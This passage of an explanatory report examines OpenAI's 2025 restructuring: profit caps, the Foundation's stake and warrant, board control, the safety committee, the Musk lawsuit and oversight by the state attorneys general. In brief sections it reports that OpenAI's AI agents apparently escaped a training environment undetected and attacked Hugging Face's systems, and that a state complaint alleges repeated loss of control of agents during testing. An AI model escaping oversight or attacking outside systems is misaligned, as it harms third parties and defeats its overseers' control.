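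So the funding explanation has better evidence than the one about competition. Investors had accepted the cap when OpenAI needed a few billion dollars. Once it needed tens of billions, they could attach conditions, and by then OpenAI had commitments it couldn't meet without their money. The cap set how profits would be divided if OpenAI succeeded, but OpenAI had to renegotiate it with the investors funding its work.

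OpenAI still has one cap, but it limits revenue payments to Microsoft rather than investors' profits. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue would stop once the payments reached $38 billion, in a deal that runs through 2030. Rolfes estimates that this will save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. The savings stay in the business and benefit all its shareholders, so the Foundation gains only through its own stake. Microsoft's profit on its shares has no limit.

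### What the Foundation received instead

The Foundation's $130 billion stake was much larger than the roughly $30 billion under discussion in January 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group, which includes former OpenAI employees, had campaigned against the original plan and called the result a substantial improvement on it. But the group still thought the public had probably lost money compared with the old structure.

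The Foundation also received a warrant, a contract that lets it obtain more shares later. OpenAI says the warrant lasts 15 years, until October 2040, and that the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" only if the share price has risen more than tenfold by then. It says the amount will increase the further the price exceeds a set level, but it has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

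A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. From a starting value of $500 billion, it would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion, or more if the company issues new shares. So the warrant pays only in the sort of outcome the cap was meant for.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed, since the Foundation benefits if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation also oversees safety, and might approve a risky model to reach that price in time. By OpenAI's description, the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires, which somewhat weakens this concern. A reckless release that raised the price in 2028 and ruined the company in 2035 would earn the Foundation nothing from the warrant. The warrant still gives the Foundation a reason to prefer a very valuable OpenAI to a cautious one.

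A recent tax filing suggests how large the warrant is. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025, plus rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. These rights are presumably the warrant, since they are separate from the 26% stake.

If they are, the filing implies a minimum size for the warrant. If $140.2 billion was 26% of OpenAI, the whole company was worth about $539 billion, and the warrant's $26.8 billion value is 5% of that. A right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share itself, so the warrant must cover shares equal to at least 5% of the company. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because a right to buy at ten times the current price is worth only a fraction of a share.

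Suppose it covers 10%, and the set price is ten times the price in October 2025. If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion in 2040, the warrant adds 10% of the $5 trillion above the threshold, or $500 billion. Ignoring dilution, the Foundation would have:

$2.6tn + $0.5tn = $3.1tn

The Foundation would have received between $8.7 trillion and $9.55 trillion under the fixed caps in the table. No warrant with this threshold could close the gap, because even one that gave the Foundation every dollar above $5 trillion would bring its total to only $6.3 trillion.

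If the caps started at seven times the $64 billion invested and rose by 20% a year until 2040, investors could take $6.9 trillion of the $10 trillion. That would leave the nonprofit with $3.1 trillion, the same as it would get from its shares and the assumed warrant. OpenAI has never published the rule for whether or how the caps would grow, so the Foundation may have given up about two thirds of its claim on an extreme success or almost none of it.

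Critics have generally assumed that the nonprofit gave up a lot. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and exchanged them for a minority stake. He thought a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In the $10 trillion case, half of the shares would be worth $5 trillion, still well below what the nonprofit would have received under a fixed cap.

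OpenAI answers that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. That claim depends heavily on the warrant, because Microsoft started with a slightly larger stake, 27% against 26%. OpenAI also says that the Foundation's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but it has not published the advisers' calculations.

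Rolfes points out that investors also cannot work out how far the warrant might dilute their shares, and expects OpenAI to leave the number of shares out of its listing prospectus too.

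## What does the OpenAI Foundation control since the 2025 restructuring?

The restructuring separated the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI Group from its share of the company's profits. The Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special kind of share called Class N stock, while its ordinary shares entitle it to part of the profits. When new investors buy in, its part of the profits shrinks, but it still appoints every director.

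### Who owns OpenAI Group

At the restructuring, the Foundation's 26% and Microsoft's 27% left 47% of OpenAI Group for other investors and employees, according to Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. OpenAI has raised money since then, and a funding round dilutes everyone who doesn't take part in it by the same rule:

new stake = old stake × (1 − money raised ÷ valuation after the round)

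The table applies this rule to the $122 billion round, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and to its next round, which is not yet complete. OpenAI is now trying to raise up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

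| Owner | October 2025 | After the $122bn round (estimate) | If OpenAI raises $20bn more (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% | 22.8% |
| Other investors and employees | 47% | 54.6% | 55.3% |

The estimates assume that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought new shares. New stock for employees would lower both stakes, and the Foundation's warrant could eventually raise its own. A smaller stake can still be worth more, since 22.3% of $852 billion is about $190 billion, while the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring.

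OpenAI filed papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but has not yet completed it. In September, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Public investors would buy shares in a company whose directors they could not choose, much as they do at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders keep control through special shares. Unlike those founders, who own their shares personally and can use them as they like, the Foundation must use its shares for a charitable purpose.

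### What Class N stock controls

The most detailed public account of the Foundation's powers is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit that set the conditions for not opposing the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms. Under the memorandum, the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors. While it holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group also needs its written approval to:

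- change the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of the company's charter that states its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue most kinds of new share that carry a vote on directors;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that especially harms the holder of Class N stock.

These vetoes protect the mission statement and the Foundation's own position. They don't cover what OpenAI Group charges, whom it serves or how it divides its profits. If the Foundation thought a price rise went against the mission, its main formal remedy would be to replace the directors who approved it, a drastic response to a pricing dispute.

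The Foundation also shares the power to remove directors. The memorandum grants it the "sole power" to appoint them but omits "sole" for removal, and Not For Private Gain calls its right to fire them "non-exclusive". So someone else, presumably the other shareholders, can remove directors too. They could not pick the replacements, but they could remove a director who had cost them money.

The Foundation can give up its Class N stock whenever its own board decides to, and it would then lose its six vetoes. The memorandum requires 21 days' written notice to California before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or a weakening of the Class N rights. Surrendering the stock isn't explicitly listed, but it would very probably count as a change of control. If so, California would have those 21 days to examine the plan and decide whether to challenge it,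 but the notice clause gives it no veto.

### Who decides on safety

The Foundation's powers are strongest on safety. OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this requirement the most important of the 20 concessions it counts in the agreements with the two states.

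The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives all the information its directors receive.

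Suppose a new model passes every internal test, a rival has just released a similar one, and a month's delay would cost OpenAI Group $1 billion in sales. The committee can still delay the release, and the directors are not allowed to object that shareholders would lose money. Few companies have a similar restriction.

But the directors could raise nearly the same objection by appealing to the mission. OpenAI's leaders have long argued that the lab must stay at the frontier to make AGI benefit humanity, and that this takes enormous sums. A director who believes this can sincerely conclude that losing $1 billion harms the mission. Directors can still consider the company's need for revenue under the rule, even though it bars them from using investors' interests as a reason.

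The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that wording doesn't help much either. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, told Fortune that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. Delaware's attorney general reads the mission more generously, as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Ebrahim's worry seems somewhat overstated, because the memorandum spells out the committee's safety powers, so a court would have more to go on than the mission. It is harder to determine how much risk the mission permits, because neither agreement defines this.

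The committee also has to find out about a danger before it can act. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment undetected and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Halting a release would not have prevented this, because the agents were still in training. The committee also has authority over development, but the critics doubt that a handful of part-time directors can realistically oversee a company of this size.

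### Prices, access and profits

The mission-only rule applies only to safety and security. On everything else, OpenAI Group's directors have the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation's board, so they must consider shareholders' interests as well as the public's. Ebrahim (2026) points out that the board itself decides how to weigh those interests.

If OpenAI refuses a laboratory access to its restricted biology model because it fears that someone there could make a pathogen, that is a safety decision, and its directors must consider only the mission. Charging more for the model than a public hospital can afford is a commercial decision, so the directors may weigh the hospital's patients against shareholders' profits. They may favour the patients, but neither agreement requires them to, however many patients would benefit.

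The same goes for the free version of ChatGPT, for royalties on drugs that customers discover with OpenAI's models, and for whether OpenAI Group pays dividends or spends the money on data centres. The strictest rule in the structure doesn't apply to these choices, which largely determine who benefits.

A plausible reason for the gap is that investors would not accept a broader rule. If directors had to ignore shareholders when setting prices, they could give the product away, and investors would have no legal ground for complaint. Few people would put $122 billion into a company on those terms. A halted release also costs investors money, but they can hope it happens rarely, whereas OpenAI sets prices all the time.

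The mission applies to prices indirectly, because the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public in everything they do, including how they use their power over OpenAI Group. In principle, a Foundation director who thinks the company is pricing out the people it exists to serve should press to replace the company's directors. In practice, that would usually mean asking fellow Foundation directors to remove themselves from the company's board, because most of them sit on both boards.

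The Foundation has a much firmer right to use OpenAI's technology itself. OpenAI Group must provide, without payment, the models, research, tools and staff the Foundation reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI Group can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The main limit is that any sharing of advanced research and intellectual property must preserve their value.

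The clause that gives the OpenAI Foundation free access could be worth a lot. In September 2026 the Foundation announced work on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. It could ask OpenAI Group for the models and engineers that such a project needs, and the company would have to provide them free. Other people benefit from this access only if the Foundation uses it to help them. A farmer who signs up to ChatGPT independently gets whatever OpenAI Group chooses to offer, at whatever price it sets.

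The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. If the year runs from the restructuring, the first report was due by late October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one. A report might reveal little about who benefits, since the memorandum doesn't require any specific figures. OpenAI could report how many free users it has but omit price changes or the share of its computing power that serves those users.

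California's officials will probably learn more than the public does, because senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. That committee seems the natural place to ask who is benefiting from OpenAI's models, but the memorandum gives it no powers over the company comparable to the safety committee's.

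### Nine directors on both boards

Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. At the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't sit on both. Both states wanted at least one more such director within a year. In July 2026 the Foundation added two banking CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but they joined both boards, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

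The Foundation met the requirement on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback. He and Kolter are now the only two of its 11 directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. To win a simple majority, they would need the votes of four directors who are also responsible for the company's business.

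Christiano is a serious choice for the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is also a sensible way to judge boards.

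But he joined to work on safety and serves on the committee that Kolter chairs, so safety oversight is a central task for both people who sit only on the Foundation's board. Every other director who could question prices or profits also helps run the company that earns those profits.

Because they sit on both boards, the Foundation's directors know the business well and can't easily claim that OpenAI Group withheld information from them. But even honest directors face a conflict when the charity's interests differ from the company's. The memorandum's remedy is annual training, meant to remind these directors that they serve the mission and nobody's private interests. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides the training together with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the charity's directors when to put the charity before the company.

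The memorandum also requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets the board decide who qualifies. In October 2025, Obsolete described four of the eight directors as plausibly not independent, which would leave the board one short of a majority. The four were Altman, who is an employee, and Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial activity.

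Personal investments add to the problem. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general to investigate the deal. A charity would normally want people with no stake in the supplier to check a contract that large, but the Foundation has few such people. The shareholdings don't show that OpenAI paid too much, and it does need chips.

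### What happened when the board used its power

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board tried to use its control against the wishes of the company's funders and staff. It dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. The board had the power to do this. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI but had no board seat, and investors had no vote on who ran the company.

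Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI's board without having a vote. It offered Altman a job leading a new AI team and made clear that his colleagues could join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Within five days, Altman was back and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone.

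Murray and Andhov conclude from this episode that commercial interests were in charge, since they prevailed over the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI accountable. That is broadly right, but this is a single case, and it is complicated by how poorly the board explained its decision. Even employees who cared about the mission had little reason to take the board's side. More of them might have done so if the board had published clear evidence of a danger.

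The crisis does show the limits of a nonprofit's legal control. OpenAI's most valuable assets were researchers, who could resign, and computing power, which came from Microsoft. The board could choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for the person it chose. If nearly everyone had left, the board would still have had full legal control of the company, but almost no staff to run it.

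Class N stock doesn't change this, and the Foundation now has more to lose from a similar fight. The nonprofit had little money before the restructuring, but today almost all its wealth is OpenAI stock. At the $852 billion valuation, a walkout that halved the company's value would cost the Foundation around $95 billion. Before dismissing a popular chief executive, its directors would have to consider how much they might lose of the grant money those shares are meant to provide.

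The safety committee's power may hold up better because it is narrower. Staff who would resign over Altman's dismissal probably wouldn't resign over a six-week delay to one model, especially if some of them shared the concern. A delay also leaves everyone in their jobs and can end as soon as the problem is fixed. But a series of long delays, or one that gave a rival a lasting lead, could provoke a staff reaction more like the one in 2023. After a listing, the share price would also reflect the cost of each delay within minutes.

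### A charity in control, or a company with a charitable shareholder?

In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would control the new company and become a significant shareholder in it, which would give it financial and technological resources to spread AI's benefits. The claim about control is legally correct. The nonprofit can appoint the company's whole board, and its committee can stop a product launch, powers that an ordinary investor with a 22% stake wouldn't have.

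Investors' behaviour also supports OpenAI's position. According to Obsolete, the same letter said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's governance. Others had reportedly demanded the right to take their money back if the nonprofit kept control. This suggests that they thought the nonprofit's power was real. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, says that the Foundation's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission and that attorneys general can enforce it. That makes the overlap between the boards less serious than in an ordinary company.

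But investors later put $122 billion into OpenAI with the Foundation still in control. They may have valued the end of the profit cap more than they feared the Foundation, or the membership of its board may have reassured them. Page Hedley, another former employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, thinks that having nearly the same people on both boards significantly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Murray and Andhov go further and call OpenAI "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

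That description fits prices, access and profits better than it fits safety. The Foundation has its own safety committee, whose chair does not sit on the company's board, and a rule excludes shareholders' interests from safety decisions. Its only power over the distribution of benefits is its general power to replace the company's directors, and most of the people who would have to use that power are those same directors. It is hard to name a decision about prices or profits that would have been different if the Foundation had owned only ordinary shares.

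EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wants the nonprofit's assets moved to an independent charity, according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition's model is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that became a for-profit company in the 1990s and transferred its charitable assets to new foundations. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the news site CalMatters that OpenAI's structure contains "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

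An independent charity could run the fund better, since it would have no reason to protect OpenAI's business and could sell its shares in the company when it liked. But if it received only the money, as the Blue Cross foundations did, the public would lose its influence over OpenAI, because nobody with a charitable duty could stop a dangerous release.

The Foundation could avoid that trade by keeping its Class N stock and giving six of its 11 board seats to people with no role at OpenAI Group, though neither attorney general asked for more than two such directors. With six, a majority of the board could oppose the company's decisions without having helped make them.

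## Who can enforce a lab's promise to benefit humanity?

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors stopped putting its mission first, the people it is meant to benefit could not sue them. A grandchild can sue a trustee who misuses money left in trust for that grandchild. But the California Supreme Court explained in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) that a charity's beneficiaries are usually too vaguely defined a group to do the same, so the attorney general is responsible for acting on their behalf.

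OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the two officials who supervise its charity answer to voters in California and Delaware, where about half a percent of the world's people live. A farmer in Kenya can't sue to enforce that mission or vote for the officials who can.

### Who may sue over a charity

In many states only the attorney general can enforce a charitable gift, according to *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article. California lets a few other people do so. Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, a ruling of the state's Supreme Court, listed those who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is the misuse of assets that someone holds for a charitable purpose:

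- the charity itself, or its voting members if it has any;
- one of its officers;
- one of its directors;
- someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back;
- the attorney general, or a private person (a "relator") whom the attorney general authorises to sue.

Directors are useful enforcers because they see what goes on inside the organization. Debra Turner, a director of a Californian charity, sued four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. During the case, the four re-elected one another and left her off the board. The lower courts then dismissed her suit because she was no longer a director. Guerrero reversed that decision, partly because it would have let accused directors end a case by removing their accuser.

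By the same reasoning, Kolter or Christiano could sue the rest of the Foundation's board and continue the suit even after losing their seat. A federal judge has held that this California statute covers OpenAI, even though it is a Delaware nonprofit, because its main office and charitable assets are in California. But either of them would have to publicly accuse their colleagues.

Outsiders can apply to become relators. Musk applied, but California's attorney general turned him down in April 2025, seeing no public interest in his case (Reuters, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025). The refusal letter, quoted by MLex, said that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use and that a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome. The rule is sensible, but it excludes many of the people who would be willing to pay for a long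 lawsuit.

Courts don't let the general public sue to enforce a charity's promises, mainly to protect charities from harassment. Because OpenAI promises to benefit all of humanity, allowing such suits would also give it about eight billion possible plaintiffs with conflicting demands, such as cheaper models or no new models at all.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued anyway as a donor, filing a case against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024. He accused them of turning a charity into a closed, profit-seeking business and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI (2025) asked the court to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had no legal right to sue (standing) and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

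In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a charitable trust has a special interest in how the charity carries it out (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She relied partly on an earlier case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The court in that case let the donor sue when the university failed to hire a qualified surgeon.

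A donor still has to show that there was a trust. Under the rules Gonzalez Rogers applied, a gift creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for an institution's general purposes. Musk said he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and its technology would be open source. OpenAI said his $38 million came without conditions. The judge left that dispute for trial. A donor who gave simply because they liked OpenAI's mission would probably have had no case.

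The trial lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about his private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that converting the charity without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". They compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm as long as he could control it, and had sued only after starting a rival company, xAI. Musk asked for up to $150 billion, to be paid to the Foundation rather than to him. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

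On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI argued that he had known enough to sue long before then. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in 2018, and in 2020 Musk publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft".

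No court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That overstates the verdict, because the jurors decided only the question of timing. Musk's lawyer was more accurate when he said there was no finding on breach of charitable trust, though his belief that he would have won on that point is untested.

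Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). There is no public sign of a ruling yet. According to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge suggested that he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. Even if Musk wins, Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to deal only with a narrow legal point about when he should have noticed the change.

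Time limits of this kind suit a single theft better than a gradual change in an organization. If a donor had sued in 2019, a court might have said that the profit cap still protected the charity, but the jury found that Musk, who sued in 2024, should have acted sooner. California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to bring such a suit, so the finding about Musk doesn't settle the matter for the public.

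The lawsuit did bring out facts that OpenAI had never published. Microsoft's profit rights, as the judge set them out, were:

| Investment | Amount | Ceiling on Microsoft's return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1bn | $20bn |
| March 2021 | $2bn | $12bn |
| January 2023 | $10bn | $60bn, rising 20% a year from 2025 |

The ceilings add up to $92 billion, so the figure that press reports called Microsoft's aim was its cap. The 20% annual rise applied to the largest part of that cap, which would have doubled in less than four years. The nonprofit had therefore lost much of its claim on very large profits before the restructuring took away the rest. This became public only because a billionaire had a grudge, although the attorneys general may well have known it privately.

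### Suing a public benefit corporation

The attorneys general's power over charities extends only to the Foundation. *Not For Private Gain* warned them before the restructuring that they would have too little power over the company if the nonprofit board they supervise did.

Shareholders are supposed to enforce OpenAI Group's own duty to the public. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, they can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation:

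2% × $852bn ≈ $17bn

Only a few very large investors could raise that much, but after a stock market listing, a small pension fund or a group of campaigners could afford to sue.

Winning would be much harder, because the directors have met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. If OpenAI Group tripled the price of its biology model for public hospitals, and the directors read a report on the patients affected before deciding that the company needed the revenue, a court would almost certainly side with them. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a forum post about the restructuring, notes that no court had ever found a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing its mission.

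Most shareholders would also lose money if they won a suit to enforce the promise, because a company that charges hospitals low prices pays its shareholders less. The Foundation is an exception because it has a large stake and a charitable duty, but most of the directors it would sue also sit on its own board.

The patients could not sue over the price. Under Delaware law, an outsider's interest in the company's public benefit does not by itself mean that directors owe that person a duty. Someone injured by a product can still sue over the injury, as with any company.

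### How well can attorneys general supervise OpenAI?

That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general. California's attorney general told the state's Supreme Court in 2022 that the office supervised more than 100,000 charities, with combined assets of over $854 billion, and could not reasonably investigate all alleged wrongdoing alone. It relied on private lawsuits as well, and even vetting relators, the private parties who seek its permission to sue, took a lot of its time (California Attorney General, 2022). The OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion at the end of 2025, equal to about a fifth of those charities' combined assets.

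The 2025 agreement, set out in the California Attorney General's memorandum, gives the state some extra help with enforcement. The 21-day notice period before a major change starts only once the Foundation has supplied every material fact. The state can hire outside experts to review the change and charge the Foundation for the cost. A San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement, and neither side can end it alone.

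Twenty-one days is still short. The state spent a year and a half investigating the restructuring, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The state can also use the paid experts only for changes that require notice. It would have to use its own staff to check whether OpenAI's annual report on its mission is accurate, or whether OpenAI's prices shut out the people it promised to serve.

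California has economic reasons to accommodate OpenAI. The memorandum begins with OpenAI's thousands of jobs, its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy and its future tax payments. Its first term keeps the headquarters in California, and Attorney General Rob Bonta listed that promise among the concessions he had won, along with safety and the protection of charitable assets. The promise to stay does nothing for beneficiaries outside California. Delaware has a similar interest, since a large part of its budget comes from companies that incorporate there.

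California has acted despite this interest. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they misled the public about their safeguards, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

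The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than charity law, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a lab with no charitable mission. The case concerns safety, and he asks for nothing on prices, access or profits. Because the Foundation is a defendant, a fine could come partly out of money meant for charity.

The lawsuit also casts doubt on the agreement's regular meetings. OpenAI had promised to give the state timely information about its operations. A year later, the state alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A company facing a lawsuit has reasons to say little, but if the allegations are true, the meetings did not give the state the openness it had bargained for.

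Neither attorney general is known to have gone to court over the 2025 commitments. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to reopen the agreement, citing evidence from Musk's case, according to the Economic Security Project. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that evidence includes more than $2 billion in personal stakes that Altman holds in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Ten other state attorneys general wrote to the federal securities regulator about Altman's dealings, but it protects investors, not a charity's beneficiaries.

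Both supervising attorneys general are elected, so voters can remove one who seems too friendly to the company, although few voters choose an attorney general based on the candidate's views on charity law. The agreement has no end date, so future attorneys general will inherit it, and some may have little interest in enforcing it.

### What happened to the nonprofit health insurers

California officials were stricter in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company called WellPoint in 1993. It sold about a fifth of the shares to the public and kept the rest. A nonprofit was still in control, as was later the case at OpenAI, and Blue Cross argued that it therefore owed nothing to charity. State regulators disagreed, and in 1996 the conversion produced two independent foundations, the California Endowment and the California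 HealthCare Foundation, which together held more than $3 billion in cash and shares.

WellPoint was easier to value because investors were already trading its shares, so officials didn't have to rely on the insurer's own estimate. When another Californian insurer, Health Net, converted in 1992, there was no share price to use, and the state had to negotiate the sum. The California Wellness Foundation began with $300 million from that deal.

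OpenAI was harder to value than either insurer. Before the restructuring, Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the nonprofit should dissolve and transfer assets worth "well north of $30 billion" to the charitable sector. By October 2025, the Foundation's stake alone was worth about $130 billion. If the nonprofit had sold its entire interest at the earlier figure, the public would have lost most of the later gain. California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit when it agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

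The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to one or more independent nonprofits, which is close to the Blue Cross result. The comparison works well for the money, since an independent charity would be free to sell its shares.

The Blue Cross approach works less well for OpenAI's mission. Blue Cross existed to help people in one state pay for health care, and a foundation with $3 billion could continue that work without running an insurer. OpenAI's mission is about how AGI turns out, and a grant-maker with no votes in the company would have much less influence over that. The new foundations also served Californians, who could at least complain to their own legislators, while a foundation for all of humanity would serve people who have no obvious equivalent.

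Public officials don't always pass such money on to charity, either. When New York's Empire Blue Cross converted in 2002, the legislature took 95% of the proceeds for the state, largely to pay for raises for health workers, and left 5% for a foundation.

### Should more people be able to sue?

Legal scholars have gradually become more willing to let donors sue. In 1959, the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law by judges and scholars, said that donors could not enforce a charitable trust merely because they had created it. The 2012 edition says they can, because attorneys general need the help and donors reasonably expect charities to keep their word. A New York court had already concluded in 2001, in a passage that *A Charitable Catch-22* quotes, that donors should be able to enforce the terms of their own gifts alongside the attorney general. The traditional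 worry is that private lawsuits drain a charity's money and serve the plaintiff's own purposes, and Musk's case illustrates it because he owned a competitor. Murray and Andhov instead conclude from his defeat that the public can't rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their rules.

Other scholars put more weight on the charity's own board. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) treats OpenAI as a charity whose board controls commercial subsidiaries. On that view, keeping the promise depends mainly on whether the directors can and will run the business for the charity's purpose. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, Chan Loui welcomed the announcement but wanted to see what would back it up. Not For Private Gain (2025), whose signatories included legal scholars, had opposed the original plan because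 the nonprofit would have lost that control.

Better boards would probably help OpenAI's beneficiaries more than wider donor rights would, because the Foundation now has so few donors. The investors who put $122 billion into OpenAI Group bought stock, so their investment gave them no charitable terms to enforce.

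## How much has the OpenAI Foundation given, and how well can a foundation choose?

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, which made it the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is 0.025% of what it owned in December.

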